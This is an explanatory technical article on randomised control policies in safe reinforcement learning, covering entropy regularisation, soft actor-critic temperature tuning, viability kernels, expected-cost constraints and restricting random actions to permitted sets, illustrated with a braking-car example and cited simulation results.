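# Randomised policies in safety-relevant control: limits on exploration, testing and deployment

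## Why a controller acts at random and what safety requires of it

A stochastic policy is a control rule that draws each action from a probability distribution, so it can act differently in the same situation. Such policies come mostly from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Randomness helps the program learn because it must try other actions to find out whether they work better. In a robot, a vehicle or a chemical plant, randomness can also cause an accident, since one badly timed action may do irreversible harm. Researchers study how much randomness to allow a controller and whether to keep any after training.

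### A vehicle and an obstacle

A car driving towards a stationary obstacle is a simple example of most of the difficulties. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses it to explain when a controller can stay safe, and *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) uses it to test learning methods.

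The state is the information the controller uses to decide, here the distance to the obstacle and the speed. The action is an acceleration, anywhere from zero (coasting) to full braking, and the controller picks a new one every tenth of a second. Each action earns a reward, which Yang and colleagues set to minus the square of the acceleration, so hard braking scores worse than gentle braking. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with a discount factor γ slightly below one that gives later rewards less weight. A rollout is one complete run of a fixed policy, from the starting position until the car stops or crashes.

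A policy, or controller, maps states to actions. A deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same state, while a stochastic policy assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in state s and then draws one. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 60 m from an obstacle, might brake at 4 m/s² with probability 0.8 and at 2 m/s² with probability 0.2. If trained on the reward alone, this car would learn never to brake, because the reward includes no penalty for coasting into the obstacle, so the problem needs a separate safety requirement.

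### Why learning needs varied actions

A learning controller receives only a reward for the action it took and is never told which action was correct, as Bista explains in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A car that always brakes hard from 100 m away therefore gathers evidence about hard braking but none about the gentler braking that would have scored better. Trying actions of uncertain value is called exploration, and choosing the action that currently looks best is called exploitation. The simplest way to mix them is to take a random action with a small probability ε and the best-looking one otherwise. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained programs to play the video game Breakout this way, starting with wholly random play and lowering the random share to 10% over the first million frames. A car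 cannot learn this way on a road, which is why much of this work is done in simulators.

The finished controller may not need any randomness. When a controller observes the full state and the reward is fixed, some deterministic policy always does as well as any stochastic one. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) starts from this standard result and describes two situations where it doesn't apply. If a cookie is hidden in one of two jars, a policy that always opens the left jar may never find it, while a random one eventually will. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can beat any player who always makes the same choice. The braking car knows its distance and speed and has no opponent, so randomness can help it find a good policy but doesn't make the policy itself any better.

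### Entropy and temperature

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its choices in a given state. For a finite list of actions it is

H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) ln π(a|s).

If a car's policy chooses among five braking levels with equal probability, its entropy is ln 5, about 1.61. If it picks one level 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, its entropy is 0.46, and a deterministic policy has zero entropy. The formula ignores what the actions do. A policy that chooses randomly between medium and slightly firmer braking can have the same entropy as one that chooses randomly between full braking and none, though only the second is alarming at close range.

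Many learning methods reward entropy directly. In the version that Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, analyse, the program looks for the policy that maximises

E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] + α E[Σₜ γᵗ H(π(·|sₜ))],

where E means the average over rollouts and α, the temperature, is the weight on entropy. Designers set α by hand or let the training program adjust it. For a finite list of actions the solution has a simple form: π(a|s) is proportional to exp(q(s,a)/α), where q(s,a) is the best total of reward and weighted entropy that can follow action a. Suppose two actions differ in q by 1. With α = 1 the policy picks the better one 73% of the time, with α = 0.1 about 99.995% of the time, and with α = 10 only 52% of the time. (In a real problem q itself shifts with α, so these figures only illustrate the formula.)

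As long as α is above zero, the worse action keeps some probability. This is true of the whole family and is awkward for a safety engineer.

"Temperature" can also mean a number that divides a trained policy's scores before the controller draws an action. This sampling temperature flattens or sharpens the distribution, which changes how closely the controller follows the learned behaviour. Unlike the learning temperature, it does not affect what the policy learns.

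### The point of no return

The failure set contains the states that the system must never enter. For the car, these are the states in which it has reached the obstacle while still moving. A car that is outside the failure set now may still enter it later, because it needs distance to stop. At speed v with maximum braking b, that distance is v²/(2b), so a car travelling at 20 m/s with maximum braking of 5 m/s² needs 40 m.

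Now suppose the car is 30 m from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s. A monitor that checks only the current distance would report no problem, but no action can prevent a collision. Even with full braking from that instant, the car hits the obstacle two seconds later at 10 m/s.

The feasible region, or viability kernel, is the set of states from which some policy can avoid the failure set forever. Massiani and colleagues require that policy to succeed with probability one. For the car, the region contains every state whose distance to the obstacle is at least v²/(2b), which is 10 m at 10 m/s and 90 m at 30 m/s. The permitted action set in a state contains the actions that keep the next state inside the region. It includes every action when the car is far from the obstacle, but only full braking at 40 m and 20 m/s.

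When a car barely has room to stop, a single random action can make a crash unavoidable. Suppose the car is 41 m from an obstacle, travelling at 20 m/s, and its stochastic policy picks coasting for a tenth of a second. The car covers 2 m, leaving 39 m. Even if it brakes perfectly from then on, it will hit the obstacle at about 3 m/s, more than three seconds after it coasted.

A particular policy may also not use the vehicle's full capabilities. A policy that never brakes harder than 2 m/s² needs 100 m to stop from 20 m/s, so at 60 m it is heading for a collision that a better policy would avoid. Hao and colleagues therefore define a feasible set for each policy. Yang and colleagues found that these sets grew during training on the braking task. After 10 iterations, many runs that started at high speed ended in crashes that full braking would have prevented. After 10,000, the policy's feasible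 region nearly filled the largest possible one. They found a similar gap in controllers that plan ahead by calculation. When the planning horizon was too short, some runs that began inside the feasible region still ended in a collision because the planner took the obstacle into account too late.

Requiring safety with probability one is a strict standard for a stochastic policy. If a controller gives coasting some probability in every state, there is some chance from any distance that it coasts too often and hits the obstacle. Starting 140 m away at 20 m/s, a policy that coasts on 10% of steps and brakes fully on the rest would hit the obstacle only if it coasted on more than fifty steps before stopping. This would never happen in a test, but the possibility still makes the policy unsafe under the definition. Massiani and colleagues therefore add a graded notion, under which a policy is δ-safe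 if it never gives more than probability δ to any action that leaves the feasible region.

### A limit in every state and a limit on average

The usual mathematical framework for safe reinforcement learning, the constrained Markov decision process, asks for something weaker than avoiding failure in every state. It attaches a cost to harmful events and limits the expected total:

E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ κ.

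If a collision has a cost of 1 and κ is 0.01, a policy that crashes in one run out of a hundred satisfies the constraint, ignoring discounting. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a process that must stay below a maximum temperature, where the constraint holds over many episodes but does not forbid any individual violation.

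A policy can also meet a limit on average harm while being unsafe from some starting states. The expectation is over starting states as well as random draws, so the framework reduces safety to a single global condition, as *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes. A car that never crashes from 100 m but always crashes from 45 m meets the limit of 0.01, provided that no more than one start in a hundred is at 45 m. A constraint that must hold in every state rules this out. So does one that must hold at every step, because, as *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) notes, a low cost at one step then cannot offset an excess at another. The algorithm in that paper may still violate the constraint while it explores, and its guarantee bounds the total size of the violations.

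The two kinds of constraint coincide when κ is zero and costs are never negative, because an expected total of zero then forces every cost to be zero. Yang and colleagues treat this case as a constraint on every state. Learning under it is hard because violations become rare as the policy improves, leaving the learner little to learn from.

On the braking task, Hao and colleagues compared four established methods that limit expected cost with their own, which learns an estimate of long-run infeasibility. They started every trained policy from the same 15 states. Three of the four established methods violated the physical stopping condition from at least one start. The fourth, constrained policy optimisation, stayed feasible, but its cost averaged 39% above the optimum, against 1% for the new method. The test is weak evidence about which algorithm is best, because it used only 15 starts on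 one simple task and was run by the new method's inventors. It does show that methods built around average cost can produce policies that cross a boundary given exactly by a formula from school physics. Expected-cost limits can also make a random mixture of behaviours the best policy available.

### How small risks compound

Suppose a controller has a 0.1% chance of drawing a fatal action at each step, independently of the others. The probability that it draws none in 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. At ten decisions per second, the chance of a fatal action within 100 seconds is therefore about 63%.

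To keep the risk over those 100 seconds below 1%, the designer has to reduce the chance of failure per step to roughly one in 100,000. Even then, an hour of operation, or 36,000 steps, has about a 30% chance of failure.

The risk of a violation can accumulate even if violations at different opportunities are not independent. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), which concerns software agents, gives the general argument. If the chance of a violation at each dangerous opportunity, given none so far, is always at least some positive ε, then the chance of at least one violation in n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches one exponentially as n grows. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) raises the same concern about controllers that keep the system safe with high probability at each moment, because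 the remaining risks can accumulate, particularly under Gaussian noise, which is unbounded.

The argument depends on the floor ε, which is absent for most of a car's journey. At a distance of 200 m and a speed of 20 m/s, for example, no single action is fatal. The danger arises in steps near the edge of the feasible region, so a controller can act at random for a long time without harm if it rarely goes there, but not if it operates there constantly.

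### Four sources of variation

Two runs of a controller can end differently because the policy draws its actions at random or because the environment varies. *Beyond Expected Return* (2023) lists random dynamics, random starting states and noisy observations among the sources of environmental variation. For example, if a speed sensor reads 19 m/s when the car is travelling at 20 m/s, the calculated stopping distance is almost 4 m too short, regardless of how the policy uses the reading.

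Training is another source of randomness. Nagarajan and colleagues point to the neural network's random initial weights and the random batches of data it learns from. Small early differences grow because a learner's actions determine what data it sees next. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports two controllers for a low-cost robot arm, trained with the same recipe and the same 100 demonstrations but different seeds (the numbers that initialise a pseudo-random generator and so fix its draws). One succeeded in 6 of 10 trials. The other failed all ten, and failed all ten again when retested. But a controller trained on 200 demonstrations went from 7 successes to 2 when retested six days later. Ten trials are too few to establish how much of such a gap comes from training.

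Last, the computation itself can vary. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUSimBench*, fixed every seed, turned off all randomness in the task, and had a simulated steel ball roll down a slope into a stack of 27 small cubes. In Isaac Lab, a widely used simulator, parallel copies of this scene differed by about 4 cm per cube, although repeating the whole run gave the same overall result. In MuJoCo Warp, repeated runs differed as well, by about 2 cm. Genesis and MJX showed no variation of either kind. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and collisions magnify these tiny differences. The measurements come from one scene on one machine and could well differ elsewhere.

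### Three views of the policy's own randomness

Of these four sources, designers control action sampling most directly, and researchers disagree about what to do with it. Some would keep rewarding randomness, because a controller that learns to keep many options open also avoids states in which few actions are safe. Others would let the controller choose at random only within the permitted action set, so that no draw can take the system out of the feasible region. A third group sees randomness as a training tool that the engineer should switch off before deployment.

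## The view that randomness should be kept because it protects

The main argument for rewarding entropy even when safety matters is that it encourages a controller to stay in states where many actions are acceptable, which are usually well away from failure. But the entropy bonus also gives every action some probability, including the worst one, so the protection depends heavily on the temperature, which sets the weight of the bonus, and on how severely the designer penalises failure.

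### What the bonus does to a single choice

Learning with an entropy bonus yields a softmax policy, which picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(q(s,a)/α). If each action leads to one definite next state s′, the action values q obey

q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ α ln Σ_b exp(q(s′,b)/α),

where b runs over the actions available in s′. In ordinary reinforcement learning the second term would be γ times the value of the best next action. Here it is larger, and it grows with the number of good alternatives. A state with four equally good actions is worth α ln 4 more than a state that offers only one of them.

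Suppose a state offers three actions with values 1, 0 and −10. At α = 1, the policy chooses the best action 73% of the time, the second 27% and the worst about 0.001%. At α = 5, the shares are 52%, 42% and 6%. The average value of the chosen action falls from 0.73 to about −0.06, but the policy is still optimal under its objective, which includes an entropy bonus that rises from 0.58 to 4.34.

A controller that faced this choice ten times a second at α = 5 would take the worst action about once every two seconds. Even at α = 1, it would have roughly a one-in-three chance of taking it within an hour. To make the worst action as unlikely at α = 5 as it is at α = 1, the designer would have to lower its value from −10 to about −53.

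### How soft actor-critic sets the temperature

A suitable α is hard to choose by hand because it depends on the size of the rewards, which differs between tasks and changes as the policy improves. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, let the designer specify an amount of randomness instead. Their algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), maximises expected reward subject to

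E[−ln π(aₜ|sₜ)] ≥ H̄ at every step t,

where H̄ is the entropy target. The temperature becomes the price of this constraint (a Lagrange multiplier). The program learns it alongside the actor, a neural network that represents the policy, and two critics, which are networks that estimate action values. Training repeats the following cycle.

1. The controller draws an action from its current policy. The program stores the state, action, reward and next state in a large memory.
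2. The program takes a random batch from that memory and moves each critic towards the target r + γ(Q(s′,a′) − α ln π(a′|s′)). Here a′ is a fresh draw from the current policy, and Q is the lower of two estimates from slowly updated copies of the critics. Taking the lower one counteracts a tendency to overestimate.
3. It adjusts the actor so as to increase Q(s,a) − α ln π(a|s) on average.
4. It measures the policy's average entropy on the batch and changes the temperature by α ← α − λ(H_average − H̄), where λ is a small step size.

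The last step adjusts α to keep the policy's entropy near the target. If the target is −1 and the entropy is −0.4, the policy is more random than required, so α falls and reward gets more weight in the actor's objective. If the entropy is −1.8, α rises.

Negative entropies are normal when actions vary continuously. The formula then uses a probability density, which can exceed one, so a narrow distribution can have entropy below zero. The usual target is minus the number of action dimensions, which is −1 for a car that controls only its braking and −6 for a simulated animal with six joints.

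In simulated benchmarks with five seeds per algorithm, the version that set its temperature automatically did well in every environment, whereas the fixed-temperature version needed a different setting for each. Haarnoja and colleagues also trained a small four-legged robot on flat ground for about two hours. It then walked up and down a slope, pushed through wooden blocks and descended steps. They credit this to entropy maximisation, but the demonstration included no robot trained without it, so it doesn't show how much of the result came from entropy maximisation and how much from the rest of the method.

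### What an entropy target leaves open

SAC's constraint is a floor under average randomness. It puts no limit on which actions the policy can draw.

A one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ has entropy ½ ln(2πeσ²), so a policy with an entropy of −1 has a standard deviation of about 0.089. If the safe limit for the action lies 0.2 above the mean, about 1.2% of draws exceed it, or one every eight seconds at ten decisions a second. Moving the mean 0.1 further from the limit reduces this to about 0.04% and leaves the entropy unchanged. An engineer who knows only the entropy therefore can't tell how often the controller will exceed the limit.

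SAC keeps actions within fixed bounds by passing each Gaussian draw through the tanh function, whose output always lies between −1 and 1. These bounds usually correspond to the motor's limits, though, and a safety limit may be much tighter. Ruling out the remaining unsafe draws requires a hard limit on the actions themselves.

With several joints, the target applies to their total entropy. A two-joint robot with a target of −2 could move one joint completely at random across its whole range if it held the other to a standard deviation of about 0.016. The target is also an average over states, which Haarnoja and colleagues wanted so that the policy could explore where the best action was uncertain and act almost deterministically where it was clear. The method links low entropy to danger only to the extent that the action values reflect the danger.

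The method also sets no upper limit on entropy. Both Haarnoja and colleagues and *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explain that a deterministic policy gives the best expected return when the controller observes everything, so reward alone should push entropy down to the minimum. Kobayashi (2023) confirmed this in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint*. SAC's entropy settled at the target in simulated walking tasks and stayed near it, so the formula's minimum works in practice as a set point.

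### A budget for the whole run

*Mind Your Entropy* (November 2025) replaces SAC's per-step entropy target with a target for total entropy over the trajectory. In the paper, Zhan, Wang and colleagues identify two faults in how SAC tunes its temperature, α. First, the critics' targets contain α, so every change in α alters the values that the critics are trained to predict. For example, if a state leads to a discounted total entropy of 20, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 2 to its value although the task has not changed. Second, the tuning rule uses only the entropy of the current step and does not account for how random the policy will be later.

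Their method, trajectory entropy-constrained reinforcement learning, learns reward and entropy separately. A reward critic Q_r estimates the discounted sum of future rewards and contains no entropy term. An entropy critic Q_e estimates the policy's discounted entropy from the next step onwards by moving towards γ(H(π(·|s′)) + Q_e(s′,a′)). The actor then maximises

Q_r(s,a) + α(−ln π(a|s) + Q_e(s,a)),

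so α enters only when the program combines the two. Finally, the program compares the predicted total, −ln π(a|s) + Q_e(s,a), with a budget. It lowers α if the total is too high and raises it if the total is too low. The budget is

ρH₀/(1 − γ),

where H₀ is SAC's usual per-step target, ρ is a scaling factor, and dividing by 1 − γ turns a per-step amount into a discounted total. For the braking car, with H₀ = −1, ρ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the budget is −100. The car could meet it with an entropy of −1 at every step, or by acting more randomly on the open road and more precisely near the obstacle.

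SAC constrains only the average entropy across states, so Zhan and colleagues overstate the contrast when they say that earlier methods impose the same entropy in every state. Their own method also uses a single temperature for all states, so the budget controls the policy's total randomness, while the action values determine where that randomness occurs.

They tested the method on eight simulated tasks with five seeds each, and it matched or beat seven established algorithms on all of them. On a simulated humanoid it scored 12,542, against 10,829 for the algorithm it extends. Of the 1,713-point gain, 626 points came from changing ρ from 1 to 20, 331 from separating the critics, and 756 from the trajectory budget. These scores average the highest returns from the last tenth of training, which overstates the performance of an unstable learner, and they measure reward rather than safety.

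The value of ρ matters for the protective argument because the best setting for the robots most likely to fall required almost no randomness. H₀ is negative, so a larger ρ means less randomness. Zhan and colleagues set ρ to 20 for the humanoid and a two-legged walker because overly random actions made these robots fall. A policy that spread this budget evenly would have an entropy of −20 per joint at each step. For a normal distribution, that means a standard deviation of less than a billionth of the action range.

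### Staying where there are many ways out

The strongest case for protection comes from Massiani and colleagues, who consider what happens when some actions would make failure inevitable. Call an action viable if it keeps the system inside the feasible region. A safe policy gives probability only to viable actions, and a distribution over n options can't have entropy above ln n. Any safe policy therefore satisfies

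H(π(·|s)) ≤ ln(number of viable actions in s).

On a grid with four possible moves, the policy's entropy is capped at ln 4 (1.39) in open ground and ln 3 (1.10) beside a cliff. For the car at 20 m/s and 40 m from the obstacle, only full braking is viable, so the cap is zero. A policy trained to accumulate entropy over time gains less of it in states with a low cap, so it learns to avoid the actions that lead there.

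The strength of this effect depends on how long the loss of options lasts. Suppose that all rewards are equal and γ is 0.95. One action leads to a state with four viable actions, another to a state with two, and the system then stays where it is. The softmax formula makes the first action about 500,000 times as likely as the second. If the two routes instead rejoin after one step, the ratio is less than 2. The policy therefore enters a state with few options fairly readily if the restriction is brief, but almost never if it is permanent. Near the cliff, this preference spreads outwards from cell to cell and fades with distance.

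Massiani and colleagues show why a simpler measure of robustness, counting the viable actions in each state the policy visits, fails. A policy could get a high count by passing through a state with many viable actions, even if most of them lead to states with hardly any. Using the policy's own entropy avoids this mistake because an action adds to the entropy only if the policy gives it some probability, and the measure then also reflects the consequences of taking that action.

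They prove that the total entropy of the best safe policy rises with the temperature, and that the policy approaches the one that maximises entropy alone. Since they define robustness as this total, the theorem doesn't establish that the policy will survive a disturbance. They support the link between entropy and surviving disturbances with experiments, and leave a precise theory of it to future work. An older textbook example also supports this link. In a cliff-walking task, a learner whose value estimates include the effects of its own random moves takes a path away from the edge, while one that assumes it will always make the best move afterwards walks right beside it.

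### Making failure expensive enough

All this assumes that the learner chooses only among safe policies, but at the start it doesn't know which actions are viable. Massiani and colleagues therefore let it choose any action and subtract a penalty p for harm. The learner maximises

expected return + α × expected total entropy − p × expected total harm,

with future terms discounted as before. Without the entropy term, some finite penalty is large enough to make the best policy safe. With it, no finite penalty suffices, because the softmax gives every action some probability.

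A weaker guarantee does hold. For any temperature above zero and any tolerances δ and ε above zero, there is a threshold p* such that, for every penalty above p*, the best policy is δ-safe, meaning that it gives no unviable action a probability above δ. Above this threshold, its probabilities for viable actions also differ by less than ε from those of the best strictly safe policy.

The policy's mode, the rule that always takes the most probable action, is therefore safe once δ is small enough. With four actions, at least one must have a probability of 25% or more, so if no unviable action reaches 25%, the most probable action is viable. A finite penalty can thus make the mode completely safe while the stochastic policy keeps a small chance of failure. Massiani and colleagues test the robustness of the mode, which they note engineers often deploy after training. The protection they describe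 therefore comes from the entropy term in the learning objective and doesn't require the finished controller to act at random.

The threshold depends on the temperature, the rewards, the discount factor and when the penalty arrives, so the theorem doesn't give one penalty that works for every problem. If the car makes a fatal error three seconds before the collision, or 30 steps at ten decisions a second, a penalty of 100 on impact is discounted to about 21 at the moment of the error when γ is 0.95. The required penalty grows exponentially with this delay. A designer can shorten the delay by penalising doomed states before the crash, but needs a way to recognise them. Very large penalties can also make neural-network training unstable. If the designer raises the temperature without raising the penalty, entropy eventually outweighs the penalty and the policy becomes less safe.

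### The cliff, the pendulum and the hopper

Massiani and colleagues first computed exact solutions on a small grid. The controller starts in the bottom-left corner and loses one point per move until it reaches the right-hand column. Three cells in the middle of the bottom row form the cliff. When a fence removed the moves into the cliff, the most probable path moved further from the edge and grew longer as the temperature rose. With entropy as the only goal, the most probable path from the left led to the top-left corner and stayed away from the target. Without the fence, a large enough penalty restored the safe behaviour.

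They then trained SAC without external disturbance on two standard simulations, using ten fixed temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0 and 25 seeds for each. They tested each policy's mode by adding uniform random noise to every action and counting how many of 100 episodes avoided the failure set.

The pendulum starts upright and fails if it tilts by 90° or more, which loses it 90 points. The reward favours a tilt of 40°, which the limited motor cannot hold. The pendulum leaned towards this target under every policy, but it leaned less under those trained at higher temperatures. The hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, earns reward for moving forward and staying upright, and is penalised if it leaves a healthy posture. The paper gives this penalty as 500 in its description and 300 in its list of settings. The table shows average success rates. Pendulum commands range from −2 to 2 and hopper commands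 from −1 to 1, so the larger pendulum noise is as strong as the motor.

| Training temperature | Pendulum, noise up to ±1 | Pendulum, noise up to ±2 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise up to ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 8% | 100% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 42% | 100% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 63% | 100% | 92% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 61% | 89% | 83% |

The pendulum results are strong evidence of protection. The noise appeared only in the test, and the controllers were deterministic by then, so the difference must come from what the policies had learned.

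The hopper results are harder to interpret. Success varied widely between seeds, and the highest temperature did worse than a temperature of 0.8 even without noise. At high temperatures, some hoppers learned to move forward slowly, while others learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright. Massiani and colleagues call standing still arguably the most robust behaviour, but a hopper that stands still isn't doing its task. The success rate measures only whether hoppers avoided failure, so the figures for high temperatures include both hoppers that move forward and hoppers that stand still.

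Both simulations stop at failure, which adds to the protection because a failed controller collects no more entropy bonus. Massiani and colleagues note that this acts as an extra penalty that grows with the temperature. On the grid, a controller in the cliff keeps collecting the bonus. The extra penalty exists only while entropy is positive. With continuous actions and SAC's usual negative entropy target, stopping early would spare the controller a series of negative terms, so an entropy bonus can work against safety. The theorems assume finite sets of states and actions and a deterministic environment, so they don't directly cover the pendulum or the hopper.

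### Fixed, falling and automatic temperatures

In these experiments each temperature stayed fixed throughout training, so the designer could set how cautious the finished policy would be by choosing a value. But that one value has to serve every stage of learning. Zhan and colleagues point out that a high temperature can stop the policy from converging, and a low one can make it settle too early on a poor solution.

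The usual remedy is annealing, which starts the temperature high and lowers it as training goes on. *Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula* (Adamczyk, Rojas and Kulkarni, 2026) derives a schedule from the physics of systems that an outside force changes faster than they can adapt. Under this schedule, the temperature falls at a rate proportional to α² divided by the square root of a measure of how large the fluctuations in reward are and how long they last. Cooling therefore slows while rewards are erratic and speeds up once they settle.

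They compared this schedule with SAC's automatic tuning and two constant temperatures on a simulated humanoid. Automatic tuning first cut the temperature so quickly that the policy became almost deterministic, then raised it again, so the policy had to readjust. The annealed temperature fell steadily, varied less between runs and led to higher returns than automatic tuning. This rebound could matter for a robot that learns on real hardware, because a controller that had become predictable would start to act more randomly again. The comparison did not measure falls or damage.

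Massiani and colleagues advise against annealing when robustness is the aim, because the temperature α affects which policy is best as well as how the learner finds it. As α approaches zero, the problem turns back into maximising return alone, and the best policy for return may run along the edge of the feasible region. If training continues long enough at the low temperature, the policy loses the caution it learned at the high one. Adamczyk and colleagues anneal towards a final temperature close to zero, so their schedule would end where this can happen.

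Automatic tuning gives the designer less direct control over caution, because the program sets whatever temperature yields the required entropy. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) note that a minimum-entropy constraint lets a policy become more deterministic than a fixed entropy weight does. They wanted a controller that explores widely within an expected-cost limit, so they kept the weight fixed. They also warn that when states and actions are continuous, a high-entropy policy may still explore little, as when a robot jitters on the spot, so they added a reward for the distance between successive states.

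An entropy floor can also conflict with safety. If the floor were 1.2 in every state on the grid, no safe policy could meet it beside the cliff, where the cap is 1.10. The controller would have to avoid those cells, even if its task lay there, or break the safety constraint. Massiani and colleagues similarly warn that minimum-entropy constraints can make parts of the state space unreachable. SAC's floor is less rigid because it applies to average entropy rather than to the entropy in each state.

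Kobayashi tried to make SAC's entropy target a true lower bound again, rather than a set point. His version adds a learned, non-negative amount Δ(s) to the target in each state, so entropy can rise above the minimum where the task allows it. He trained 24 seeds for each of three simulated robots in two simulators and tested every policy 100 times. During the tests, small random actions replaced 5% of the controller's actions for a hopping robot and 20% for the others. The modified policies earned higher returns than ordinary SAC under this disturbance and used gentler actions, but they sometimes did worse without it.

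He also tried the method on a real robot arm, where the controller adjusted the arm's stiffness and damping as it followed a moving target. When a person guided the arm by hand, which had never happened in training, the tracking error exceeded 5 cm for 1.8% of the time with the modified method and 2.7% with ordinary SAC. With a weight of about half a kilogram in the gripper, the figures were 1.6% and 2.4%, but settings chosen without learning did best, at 1.3%. The results varied a lot, and Kobayashi trained only five models per method, so the experiment supports the protective view modestly.

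### Protecting the return

A separate line of work asks whether entropy protects performance when the environment changes. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, imagine an adversary that may alter how the environment responds, within limits, after seeing the policy. They prove that

worst-case objective ≥ exp(J(π; r̄) + ln T).

On the left is the lowest value of reward plus entropy that the adversary can force. On the right, J is the same kind of objective in the original environment with α = 1, T is the number of steps, and r̄ is a more pessimistic reward:

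r̄ = (1/T) ln r + H(s′|s,a).

The logarithm makes very low rewards count heavily, and the second term favours actions whose results are already unpredictable, since an adversary gains less by disturbing them. Training on r̄ therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for performance on r. With a finite set of actions, this guarantee covers adversarial changes up to a limit of at least T times the policy's average entropy, so a more random policy is protected against larger changes.

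The theorem applies to a policy trained on r̄ but gives no guarantee for r̄ itself. Computing r̄ requires knowing how unpredictable the environment is, unless its unpredictability is the same everywhere. The guarantee also covers an unusual set of changes, and Eysenbach and Levine warn that it may not extend to the sets that control engineers normally use. Their analysis and experiments indicate that the temperature has to be fairly high before the benefit appears.

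In one experiment, a simulated robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search program looked for the most harmful displacement of the hole. Both the entropy-trained policy and a standard one succeeded almost every time when the displacement was small. At 1.5 and 2 cm only the entropy-trained policy succeeded, and at larger displacements neither did. In another experiment, the robot pushed a puck to a target, and an external disturbance moved the puck after 20 steps. Only the policy trained at the highest temperature coped with large shifts.

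Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar benefit with noisy sensors. They used another common algorithm to train ten controllers at each of five entropy settings on chaotic systems, then measured how much performance each lost when its observations became noisy. Those trained with entropy regularisation lost less. Each policy's actions had the same spread in every state, so the advantage can't have come from acting more precisely in dangerous places. The researchers link the advantage to smoother networks, whose outputs change less when their inputs or weights do.

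Both results concern performance, whereas Massiani and colleagues ask whether the system stays out of the failure set. A policy with a good guaranteed return may still enter the failure set if failure reduces its reward only slightly. Conversely, the motionless hopper never fell but earned poor returns.

The protection can come from what the controller learns or from the random choice of actions at deployment. On the pendulum, entropy changed what the controller learned, and the benefit remained after Massiani and colleagues removed the randomness. Eysenbach and Levine also placed a new obstacle in the puck's path after training. The stochastic policy often got past because it had learned many routes and picked among them at random, though this also sent some runs into the obstacle. The deterministic policy from standard training almost always hit it. A controller that always takes its policy's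 most likely action repeats one route from a given start, so an obstacle on that route stops every run.

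## The view that random choice must be confined to permitted actions

An entropy bonus leaves some probability on every action, so it gives only partial protection. Other researchers prefer to exclude dangerous actions from the random choice altogether. They argue by induction. Suppose the system starts in the feasible region, the policy can choose only permitted actions, and every permitted action keeps the system in the region. Then the system stays in the region for as long as the controller runs. The failure set lies outside the region, so the system never enters it, and there is no small risk at each step that could compound over time.

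The argument holds however the policy spreads its probability among the permitted actions. A controller that chooses among them uniformly, with the highest entropy the set allows, is as safe as one that always picks the same action. Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients*, write the requirement as

P[a ∉ S(s)] = 0 for a drawn from π(·|s),

where S(s) is the permitted set. A permitted action must leave the system able to stay safe whichever of the possible disturbances occur.

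### Why the motor's limits are not enough

Every actuator has limits, and the car's brakes restrict any random draw to decelerations from 0 to 5 m/s². These limits are the same in every state, but the set of permitted actions shrinks as the car approaches the obstacle.

A car travelling at 20 m/s is d metres from an obstacle and can brake at up to 5 m/s². If it brakes at a m/s² for a tenth of a second, it ends up d − 2 + 0.005a metres away at a speed of 20 − 0.1a m/s. It then needs at least (20 − 0.1a)²/10 metres to stop. If d is 42 m or more, every braking level leaves enough room. At 41 m the car must brake at about 2.5 m/s² or harder, and at 40 m it must brake at the full 5 m/s². A controller restricted to choosing randomly between 0 and 5 m/s² can therefore still choose, at 41 m, a braking level that makes a collision unavoidable.

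With continuous actions, a safe policy's entropy can be at most the logarithm of the permitted interval's width. For the car, this maximum is ln 5 (1.61) on the open road and ln 2.5 (0.92) at 41 m, and it falls towards minus infinity as the car nears 40 m.

### Keeping a continuous draw inside a limit

Suppose a policy draws its action from a Gaussian with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.3, and the highest permitted action is 0.8. About 25% of the draws exceed the limit.

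The simplest remedy is clipping, which replaces any draw above 0.8 with 0.8. A quarter of all actions then land exactly on the limit, and the average action falls from 0.6 to 0.55. Because the clipped distribution gives a single point positive probability, it has no ordinary density, and its continuous entropy is minus infinity. The original Gaussian's entropy is 0.215, and an entropy bonus based on that figure rewards randomness that clipping removes before it reaches the motor. The figure would stay the same if the mean drifted up to 2, although the controller would then choose 0.8 more than 99.99% of the time.

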